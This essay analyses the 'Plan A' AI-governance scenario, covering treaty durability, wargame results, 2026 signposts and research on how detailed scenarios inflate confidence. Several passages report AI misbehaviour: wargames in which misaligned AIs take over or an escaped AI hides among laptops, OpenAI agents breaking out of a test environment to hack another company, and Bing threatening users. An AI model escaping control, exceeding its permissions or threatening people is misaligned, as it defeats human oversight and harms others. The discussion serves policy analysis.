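The case for Plan A over Plan S depends heavily on how long agreements last. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and a 25-year halt would have only about a one-in-five chance of surviving intact. Supporters of a shutdown can reply that a simpler deal would last longer, or that dismantling the chip supply would make a collapse less dangerous.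 Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he were convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. If a ten-year slowdown turned out to require trusting Beijing, he would want to go faster.

Some supporters of a halt would use the time to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetics, so that wiser people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo answered that raising the whole population's intelligence enough would take at least 40 years even if everything moved very quickly, and that smarter people might just be better at racing to build AI. Many of the people building advanced AI today are already very intelligent.

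Other readers object to the handover of power to AIs in 2040. Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan, wants it to happen more slowly, and Zvi believes the authors would prefer that too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the authors seem careful not to call the handover wise. They have reason to be careful, since one of them admitted in the comments that making AIs competent at moral philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

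Ramez Naam thinks the restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and bar unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors intend to prevent authoritarianism, but says that many people who caused it in the twentieth century also meant to prevent it. Zvi replies that Naam compares the plan with a world where AI develops freely and nothing goes badly wrong.

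Kokotajlo says the plan has no global regulator because each country regulates its own companies, which answers the charge that the plan creates a world government. He also says openness would make it harder for a president to hide secret loyalties in an AI. These points are less reassuring to someone who objects to governments tracking computing power at all, and that person may reasonably prefer a somewhat higher risk from AI.

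### What happened in about a hundred games

The group has run the 100 games mentioned in the title of the 80,000 Hours interview chapter "Playing out the Plan A scenario 100 times", but only about 10 of them started from Plan A. Most of the others began with no deal, a few months before AI automates AI research. In those, the players usually raced until they had superintelligent systems that could easily have taken over. Presidents often changed their minds after an alarming incident, such as an AI escaping, but usually too late.

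Three or four games ran out of time in the same position, before it was clear who would win. After an AI escaped, governments had shut down most of the world's data centres and begun to rebuild slowly under an international agreement. The rogue AI was still moving between small groups of laptops, and America, China or both were running covert projects.

The Plan A games began with the American and Chinese governments having informally agreed to something like the plan, and the players had to negotiate the details. These games went much better on average, but several failed. In roughly two of the failures, the players limited computing power without opening up research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president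 became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

If three games out of ten failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The games also began after a major deal with China, which Kokotajlo considers one of the least likely steps. They are more useful for showing how the plan fails than for estimating how often, and here they support his view that governments should not drop open research as if it were optional. His co-authors had been less sure of this, and some thought that ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

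Kokotajlo said that Plan A, once governments had adopted it, would most likely fail because regulators would approve a dangerous system they believed was safe. He worries most about the early years, when regulators have had little time to learn. His next concern is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. He thinks the world would then be no worse off than without a deal, because scientists would understand AI better. Davidson's objection casts doubt on this, since countries that resumed racing would also have far more chips if nobody had destroyed them.

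### What the authors would change

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. He changed his mind mostly because of feedback. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made real sacrifices. The benefits would also begin at once, which matters if a breakthrough comes while diplomats are still talking. He expects China to catch up only a little, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

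The new sequence needs the same equilibrium check as the old one. If America slows down first, China gets part of what it wants without conceding anything and may decide to wait. Washington could respond by giving its limits an expiry date and renewing them only if China adopted similar ones. Kokotajlo imagines negotiating China's part of the deal within about four weeks, which seems very fast for a deal that includes inspections. A rerun should include a version in which the talks take two years.

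He also regrets that readers found it hard to tell recommendations from predictions, a problem Ngo describes as "selective optimism". Everything is meant as a prediction of what would follow, except the main recommendations listed in a supplement. The citizen's dividend shows why this can be confusing. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the much smaller payments to foreigners are their prediction of what American politics would allow. Kokotajlo himself would like the payments to become equal in the long run. Marking each event in the text as a recommendation or a prediction would have prevented much of this confusion.

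Other revisions have been smaller. The team clarified its employment figure after a reader mistook it for the opposite of the unemployment rate. It also promised to credit an earlier proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects after a co-author of that proposal complained. Hamamoto reports that the group published tentative ideas for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September, so it has acted on two of the main criticisms without rewriting the story.

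### Choosing what to do now

Nobody in 2026 can carry out a plan that begins with a presidential decision in 2029, but people can take the early steps. The best of these would also be useful if governments chose something else. The AI Futures Project has a list of modest policies for 2027, and four of the ideas that Kokotajlo mentions meet that standard reasonably well.

| Step | Use in Plan A | Use otherwise | Weakness |
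|---|---|---|---|
| Build verification hardware | AI companies can keep serving customers while training stops | A shutdown also needs inspections | Little use if no government wants limits |
| Track AI chips | Fewer chips for covert projects | Makes export controls easier to enforce | Also helps a government choose targets for sabotage |
| Protect whistleblowers | Staff can reveal cheating | One of the few checks on a company in a race | Staff may not know what an AI is hiding |
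| Limit the share of compute used for research | Practice for a stricter agreement | Slows the race at home | Total compute keeps growing |

Kokotajlo says Plan A doesn't strictly require new verification technology. Inspectors could go to every data centre tomorrow and feel the chips to confirm they were cold and switched off. The new equipment would allow services that customers use to keep running. He thinks a crash programme could have the new monitored data centres working in 6 to 18 months. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2028, his median estimate, that work has to begin between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

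The limit on research is the most ambitious of the four. Companies might have to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. Suppose research now takes half. The limit would cut it by 60 per cent, but if total computing power kept doubling every seven months, research would be back at its old level in about nine months. A fixed share would therefore delay the growth of research computing by only about nine months, though that could still be valuable during a negotiation. For a longer delay, the government would have to lower the share repeatedly or limit total computing power.

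### Signposts and the events of 2026

A signpost is useful only if people agree beforehand on what it would mean. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them occurred within a set time, everyone would become more open to slowing down. Both sides could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

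A planner can still use signposts privately to decide when to change the plan. For Plan A, the signposts might look like this, with dates based on Kokotajlo's estimate for automated research.

| Assumption | Signpost | Deadline | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| America will restrain its own companies | A binding limit on training or research | End of 2027 | Prepare for a deal without an American example |
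| China will bargain over AI | Official talks that cover data-centre inspections | End of 2027 | Put more effort into domestic regulation |
| Each side can check the other | Engineers from both countries test the same device | Mid-2028 | Plan to switch chips off and send inspectors |
| Companies can open their research | One leading company shows outsiders its training records | End of 2027 | Design the deal around auditors |

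Several events since July 2026 bear on these assumptions. That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was worse misbehaviour than he had expected by then. He also thought governance was going better than expected, because the American government had proved more willing to confront AI companies.

The laboratories then paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses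 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Companies will evidently stop for a while when their own systems alarm them, which makes a slowdown somewhat easier to imagine. But each company set its own terms, so the signpost of a binding limit has not appeared.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The announcement supports the assumption that Beijing will talk about advanced AI, and it came three years before the scenario's deal. It provides little evidence about whether either government would admit inspectors, which is the harder assumption.

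Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so it does not meet Kokotajlo's condition that America first accept real costs. The outside auditors could become a step towards the weaker system Cotra expects if they get enough access and can publish their findings. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. This makes binding limits by the end of 2027 less likely, but it doesn't refute Plan A, which depends on his successor.

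Timing may be the most serious problem. In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the intelligence explosion to 2027. If that is right, AI will be improving itself before the 2028 election, and the president who is supposed to propose the deal will take office too late. An 18-month programme to build monitored data centres would have had to start by the middle of 2026. Plan A would then need a version that begins under the present administration, with American limits that Congress or the president could impose within months, and with inspectors checking that the chips are switched off.

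## How much a finished scenario should change a reader's confidence

Someone who reads Plan A to the end, or watches players carry a treaty through several games, will probably be more confident that the plan would work. Some of that confidence is justified, because the authors had to answer every problem they noticed. The rest may come just from spending hours picturing a future in which things go well.

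### What a scenario can support

A finished scenario can seem to support three claims at once. For the decades-long halt, they are:

- Someone can describe a world in 2050 without superintelligence, including who holds power and which AI systems people still use, and the description does not contradict itself.
- The halt could lead to that world, because at least one believable chain of events gets there from the signing.
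- The halt probably would lead there if governments signed.

A written scenario directly tests whether the ending makes sense, because anyone can search the description for contradictions. It only partly supports the claim that the plan could work, and only after people who know the subject have checked the steps. For example, a specialist on inspections has to find the inspections believable, and a specialist on China has to find Beijing's actions believable. Shell's managers could describe a world with plenty of oil, but the description stopped being believable once Wack's team listed the three "miracles" it required.

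Checking one route, however carefully, does not show how often the plan would succeed. Plan A estimates that separately, and Lifland, who co-wrote it, put the chance of a great future at only 42 per cent. A reader who finishes the scenario and concludes that a great future would probably follow is more optimistic than Lifland.

Readers can't tell from the word "could" how likely an outcome is. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. A reviewer who thinks the halt could work should give a probability, because a legislator may assume 80 per cent when the reviewer meant 15.

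### Testing the red flag with numbers

Turner and Kokotajlo think that failing to write a plausible scenario for a plan should count heavily against it, while succeeding should count only a little in its favour. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows when they are right.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 plans would work if governments adopted them. Authors manage to write a plausible scenario for 18 of those 20 plans (90 per cent) and for 48 of the 80 that would not work (60 per cent). So 18 of the 66 plans with a scenario would work (27 per cent), compared with 2 of the 34 without one (6 per cent). A reader who started with 20 per cent confidence in a plan should therefore move up to 27 per cent if its author manages to write a plausible scenario and down to 6 per cent if the author fails.

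The claim holds for these numbers, but other authors and reviewers would have different success rates. The table keeps the starting point at 20 per cent.

| Who writes and who judges | Workable plans that get a scenario | Unworkable plans that get one | Chance the plan works, if the author succeeds | Chance the plan works, if the author fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
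| A brilliant storyteller with lenient readers | 98% | 90% | 21% | 5% |
| An unimaginative author | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| A good author with strict reviewers | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

A brilliant storyteller can bring almost any plan to a good ending by inventing a Chinese leader who happens to want a deal or a scandal that frightens the president, so their success is almost no evidence that the plan would work. An unimaginative author may give up on a good plan because they didn't think of the right offer to Beijing. Their failure is also weak evidence, and lowers the plan's chance of success only from 20 to 16 per cent. Before anyone drops the plan, a second author should try, preferably one who believes in it.

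Strict reviewers do the most to make a successful scenario informative. If specialists reject most of the stories written for bad plans, a story they accept raises the chance that its plan is good to 50 per cent. Finding such reviewers is a better use of effort than making the scenario longer.

Repeated drafts also weaken the evidence. Suppose the author gets three independent tries and needs only one success. An unworkable plan then gets a plausible story 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³), a workable one gets it almost always, and a success raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the plan is workable to only 21 per cent. This applies when the author changes only the story, not the policy. An author who adds a verification programme between drafts has produced a different plan, probably a better one. Authors should therefore report how many drafts failed and what they changed after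 each.

Few people publish a scenario they could not finish, so readers mostly see successes, although they would usually learn more from a failure. When a plan has no published scenario, readers cannot tell whether anyone tried to write one.

The reader's starting estimate matters more than any of this. In the original example, a success multiplies the odds by 1.5, whatever they were. A reader who began at 5 per cent ends at about 7, and one who began at 50 per cent ends at 60. Both updated correctly on the same scenario, yet the gap between them grew from 45 percentage points to about 53.

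### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate a plan's chances is to multiply the probabilities of its steps, as in the earlier example of ten events. If a plan needs twelve steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the result is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent.

Multiplying the chances of each step in a plan gives a result that is very sensitive to the estimates. For a plan with twelve steps, the result is 54 per cent if each step has a 95 per cent chance, 28 per cent if each has 90, and 7 per cent if each has 80. Nobody can tell whether the chance that Congress keeps funding the inspectors is 90 or 95 per cent, so the calculation cannot settle whether the plan would probably work. A critic can also split each step in two and give each half 90 per cent, which lowers the result to 8 per cent without any change to the plan. If the original step had a 90 per cent chance,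 each half should have about 95.

The steps also affect one another. A Chinese government that has admitted inspectors for five years is more likely to admit them in the sixth, so the probabilities of later steps should reflect that.

A defender of the plan can fairly reply that the 28 per cent figure covers only the written route, which is one example of how the plan could succeed. If Beijing refuses an offer in 2029, Washington can try again after an AI accident in 2030, or start with limits on its own companies and invite China to match them. Three independent routes, each with a 28 per cent chance, give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, more than twice the chance of the written route alone.

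Real routes are not independent, though. All of Plan A's routes need researchers to solve alignment and regulators to recognise a dangerous system. If the three routes share four of their twelve steps, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 63 to 53 per cent, and if they share eight, it falls to 41 per cent. The chance that all four shared steps succeed is 66 per cent, so adding more routes that need those steps cannot raise the plan's chance above that.

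Planners can use this to decide what to work on. If the routes share four steps, adding a fourth route would raise the overall chance of success from 53 to 59 per cent. Raising the chance of one shared step from 90 to 99 per cent, perhaps through better tests for hidden goals in AI systems, would help about as much and may be easier than arranging a new diplomatic strategy.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

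Every detail an author adds makes a story less likely to happen exactly as written, but readers often feel that it makes the story more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. A suspension has to be at least as likely as the combination, since it could also happen without an invasion, but the first group's estimate was less than a third of the second's. A second question for the forecasters, and one for students at the University of British Columbia,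 had the same result.

| Who judged | Event alone | Same event with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise sharply and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

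Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will be biased towards expecting success, because a plan succeeds through a sequence of steps that each look likely. Failure can be just as probable overall, but it can happen in many ways that each look unlikely. In the twelve-step plan, a reader can dismiss each possible failure as a one-in-ten chance and overlook the 72 per cent chance that at least one occurs.

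Tversky and Kahneman also studied motives. They had 171 students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and rank what the police might conclude. For half of the students, one possibility was that he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent of them ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. For the other half, the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked it as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes an act seem more likely when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

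An author who checks whether a scenario's world is in equilibrium has to find a reason for everything China does, and the less obvious reasons are the most impressive. The check improves the plan by removing steps that nobody would take. It also makes the remaining steps more persuasive than they should be, because the scenario then explains why Beijing might sign an agreement but leaves out its reasons to refuse.

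One defence of the forecasters is that they read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* answers that each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody had a reason to read it that way. Another defence is that the mention of Poland gave the forecasters a useful idea. A reader of Plan A can benefit in the same way. Someone who learns for the first time why China might accept a deal has good reason to become more hopeful. But that person should then raise their estimate for the whole plan by at least as much as their estimate for the written story.

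The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected more broadly that errors of this kind can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as the economist Jason Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings. Whoever is right, a reviewer can easily try the frequency wording by asking, "Of 100 worlds in which governments sign this treaty, in how many does it last ten years?"

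It is also unclear how far the results carry over to AI plans. The forecasters were judging events they considered very unlikely, and the difference was a third of a percentage point, so a long scenario would not necessarily triple an estimate that began at 20 per cent.

### Imagining an outcome

A story may make an outcome seem more likely even without a clever explanation of what causes it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some of the students to explain the victory as well made no further difference.

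In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. Perhaps the students already had a firm idea of how many games the team would win. If so, imagining an outcome should shift estimates more when there is no past record to base them on, as with treaties on superintelligence.

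As a precaution, a review panel could adapt Carroll's design. Half the panel would read a scenario in which the treaty succeeds, and the other half would read an equally detailed one in which it collapses. If the two groups put the chance of success at 45 and 15 per cent, most of the difference comes from which scenario they read. They can then exchange scenarios and try to agree on an estimate.

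### Tetlock's experts

Scenario consultants often recommend imagining many different futures to correct overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who measured the accuracy of political experts for about 20 years, tried this on some of those experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006).

The experts imagined various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. They worked through specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding, the Atlantic provinces trying to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave these futures added up to roughly 100 per cent. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average.

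Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more. Foxes usually forecast better, but they did worse in this exercise, especially when they specialised in the subject, because they took the strange possibilities seriously while hedgehogs scoffed at them. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that the inflation was greater for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse. When Tetlock pointed out the faulty totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the relative odds they had formed during the exercise.

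AI scenarios are long, detailed stories about change, and their most careful readers are often open-minded specialists. If Tetlock's results carry over, the people best qualified to review Plan A are also the most likely to become too confident that it will work, or that a disaster they have just read about will happen.

Probabilities that total 158 per cent are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. The evidence that the exercise damaged accuracy is weaker. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but those who expected Canada to break up would have looked wise if it had. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

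*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment that partly corrects the gloomy picture. In the first year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 people to different kinds of training or to none. Scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to imagine more possibilities and draw decision trees, but also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start from reference classes (records of similar past cases) and to average several estimates.

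Both kinds of training improved accuracy over the year, and probability training improved it more. On the tournament's scoring scale, zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. In a question's first week, people who worked alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the untrained and scenario-trained forecasters both scored 0.40, and those with probability training scored 0.36.

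Imagining scenarios therefore doesn't have to harm judgment, at least when people learn to check their arithmetic. But the training covered questions that stayed open for about three months on average, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The forecasters also got feedback on how often they had been right, which someone who reads a scenario about 2040 does not get. Neither experiment measured whether people made better decisions.

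### False confidence and anchoring

Turner and Kokotajlo concede two dangers that these experiments help to explain. An author may grow more confident after making a plan concrete, while still confused about the parts the story skips. An author may also anchor on one scenario and treat it as the starting point for every later judgment. They call anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and they mention that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

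Advocates of scenario writing respond to the worry about false confidence by arguing that writing a scenario still clears up more confusion than abstract argument does, and that outside reviewers can find the confusion that remains. It is plausible that writing clears up confusion, since that is how the missing verification technology was noticed. But an author can become less confused and too confident at the same time. If a plan has fifty problems and the author has found and solved five, the author will feel they have made progress without knowing about the other forty-five.

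Outside reviewers are good at finding gaps, such as a treaty that omits Taiwan, but the vivid story can inflate their confidence too. It would be better to ask them how likely the plan is to work when they have read only a one-page summary, and again after they have read the full scenario. If a reviewer's estimate rises from 20 to 45 per cent, they should be able to name what they learned. They may not have realised that China could catch up in the way the scenario describes, which is a reason to change the estimate. The impression that "it all hangs together" is a weaker reason, because it mostly reflects the quality of the writing.

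One proposed remedy for anchoring is to favour policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. This reduces anchoring on a single story. But when Tetlock's experts imagined many branches, the probabilities they assigned added up to 158 per cent. A team that writes eight scenarios about a treaty may likewise come to think all eight are quite likely.

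In a master class published by Edge, Tetlock calls totals above one a warning sign of incoherence, and the check takes only a few minutes. Suppose a reader finishes a scenario about the halt and puts its chance of success at 35 per cent. Asked separately about the ways it might fail, the reader gives these answers:

| Outcome | First answer | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The halt succeeds | 35% | 25% |
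| China never agrees | 25% | 18% |
| America leaves the agreement | 30% | 21% |
| A covert project succeeds | 15% | 11% |
| Improved methods defeat the limits on chips | 35% | 25% |
| Total | 140% | 100% |

If only one of these outcomes can happen first, the answers must add up to 100 per cent, and dividing each by 1.4 lowers success to 25 per cent. That is still generous, because scaling assumes that the reader inflated every answer equally. The reader probably inflated success more, having just spent three hours on it and perhaps a minute on each failure. The table also leaves out failures that nobody thought of.

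Mellers and colleagues' results suggest starting with a reference class. A reader might first ask how many arms-control agreements of similar ambition lasted ten years, then adjust for what the scenario shows about AI. START and the Iran deal would both belong in that class. People will disagree about what else does, but arguing about whether chips resemble warheads is more useful than arguing about whether the scenario felt realistic.

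Tetlock also warns in the master class against replacing the question "is this an accurate forecast?" with "is this an interesting story?" Authors can help readers avoid this by putting the estimates in a plain table on a separate page, with the failures described as fully as the success.

### When waiting for better evidence is a mistake

Setting scenarios aside until someone has better evidence can be harmful, for reasons Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They were answering politicians and researchers who want AI rules to meet a high standard of evidence, rather than writing about scenarios. One of those politicians is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an AI safety bill that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

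They argue that the available evidence systematically leaves out certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have never happened, and a clean record is only weak evidence that they won't. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Industries that fear regulation also have an interest in asking for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

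The argument is especially strong for superintelligence. The only conclusive evidence that a halt can last for decades would be one that already has. A government that waits for this evidence will keep racing in the meantime, with no proof that racing is safe either.

Asking for a reliable forecast instead of a scenario does not help much. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, a review, finds fundamental weaknesses in all existing methods of forecasting rare and very consequential events, including expert judgment and prediction markets. It concludes that scenario planning has problems too, so the weakness of forecasts does not make a scenario more reliable. But a critic who rejects a scenario for lacking a well-tested probability is asking for something nobody can provide.

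Casper and colleagues argue that how to act on thin evidence depends on the type of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They write that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, documenting computing power, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

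Plan A would track chips and protect whistleblowers. Both measures are close to proposals on Casper and colleagues' list, and a government could adopt them on the basis of a merely plausible scenario. Plan A also includes a ban on training, which is a substantive measure, and Casper and colleagues' argument does not show that a scenario is enough to justify such a ban.

How much confidence a government needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is considering four commitments, each worth 100 points if the plan works and nothing if it doesn't. It should accept a commitment whenever the chance of success times 100 exceeds the points it gives up to make it. The last three columns use the estimates from the example of 100 plans.

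| Commitment | Cost | No plausible scenario (6%) | Nobody has tried (20%) | Plausible scenario (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for verification research | 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Limit research computing at home | 10 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Sign a ten-year treaty | 25 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Sign and close the chip factories | 50 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The scenario does not affect the decision on the smallest commitment or the largest. Even a 6 per cent chance of success is enough to justify paying for verification research, so a government would be mistaken to demand strong evidence first. The scenario can affect the two decisions in between, which are whether to sign the treaty and whether to close the factories. At 27 per cent, the treaty is only just worth signing. A reader who raised that estimate to 50 per cent after an absorbing story might close the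 factories as well, while one who thought the reviewers too lenient would not sign the treaty.

Nobody knows the true values of numbers like these, but a government deciding whether to sign is implicitly judging whether the chance is above 25 per cent. Writing down an estimate lets other people challenge it.

Opponents of a plan can also cite unprecedented dangers. A critic of the halt could write an equally plausible scenario in which the agencies that monitor researchers help a president seize power. We have no record from which to estimate how likely that is. Anyone who accepts thin evidence as a reason to act against a runaway AI should also accept it as a reason to add safeguards against abuse by those agencies.

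Some process rules are expensive. Casper and colleagues argue that their proposals would cost companies little more than paperwork, and that leading developers had already promised the most burdensome ones. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their training methods is also a process rule, and it would produce a great deal of knowledge, but even Cotra, who supports openness, admits that it would cost American companies a great deal. A rule that costly needs just as much evidence when it is a process rule. A government could first open one company's training records to a few outside experts and see what they find before requiring openness from every company.

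## What the record shows about scenarios and decisions

The experiments on imagined events measured what people believed after picturing a future. They did not measure whether organisations make better decisions after a scenario exercise, which a government needs to know before paying for one. A government may also ask how often AI scenario writers have been right, since *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

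### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains some unknown quantity, the range is usually too narrow. In Paul Schoemaker's experiments with business students, reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), working through scenarios generally led to wider ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement only up to a point. If a minister hears that a verification programme will take between one month and 40 years, the range is almost certainly right but too wide to plan with.

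*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) compared management students who used different planning methods. Students who went through a scenario process showed less framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a loss instead of a gain. They also did better on the study's measure of decision quality. But the decisions were made in exercises, so nobody could check them against real outcomes.

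Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consultancy, in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001). They found some signs that firms using scenario planning performed better, but the results were mixed, and they called both studies exploratory. The water study also had a narrow setting, since Britain has only a few dozen water companies and a regulator limits what they can charge. Even a clear link would not prove that scenario planning improves performance, because well-run firms may be more likely to try it.

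The randomised forecasting tournament described earlier is stronger evidence that scenario training can help, but it measured only forecasts, and people with a good forecast can still make a bad decision.

The finding about ranges probably carries over to governments, since officials can be as overconfident as students. The findings about decisions and profits carry over less well. A student working on a business case doesn't have to deal with voters, a colleague whose budget is at stake or a foreign government planning a response. A company can compare its profits with a rival's within a year or two, while a government that signs a ten-year treaty may wait most of the decade to learn whether it chose well. These studies also did not test scenario scrutiny, since they concern methods that use several futures.

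### Shell as evidence

People who recommend scenarios usually mention Shell, and most of what they repeat comes from Pierre Wack and others who worked on Shell's scenarios. If a planning team had made an equally good case for a crisis that never came, it would have had no reason to write about it for *Harvard Business Review*.

The Shell case is still good evidence that the method can expose a bad assumption. Wack's team found that Shell's existing plans depended on three "miracles". It presented its scenarios in September 1972, 13 months before the embargo, so it did not have the benefit of hindsight.

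The Shell case is much weaker evidence that scenarios made the company more successful. The main insight came from studying the oil producers' interests, and an analyst could have put the same reasoning in an ordinary memo. Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. A historian with access to the company's records could compare those centres with the rest and see which had cancelled refineries or tankers before October 1973. This would be a better study than any yet done on the case. The managers who listened may have been better managers anyway, but the comparison would still be fairer than judging scenarios by Shell's reputation alone.

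### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay is the best-known AI scenario whose dates have mostly passed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a review on the forum LessWrong, graded the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The table corrects a counting error in the published totals.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
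| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The reviewer found this impressive, and it is impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT. But the percentages are rough, because one person did the grading and the predictions vary in difficulty. The share of correct predictions also fell each year, as expected when each year of a story builds on the one before.

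Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine several models into systems where the models check one another's work. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he says the number is already in the billions. He thinks he was partly lucky to get the exact years right.

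His misses are more useful to someone judging a policy plan. He predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. His largest error was predicting a wave of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate worlds for different political groups. He now suspects he assumed that the politics of American technology companies would stay as they were in 2021. Instead, the companies became less eager to steer public debate, and some changed sides. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, also counts the missing propaganda among the errors, though he co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario and praises this one highly.

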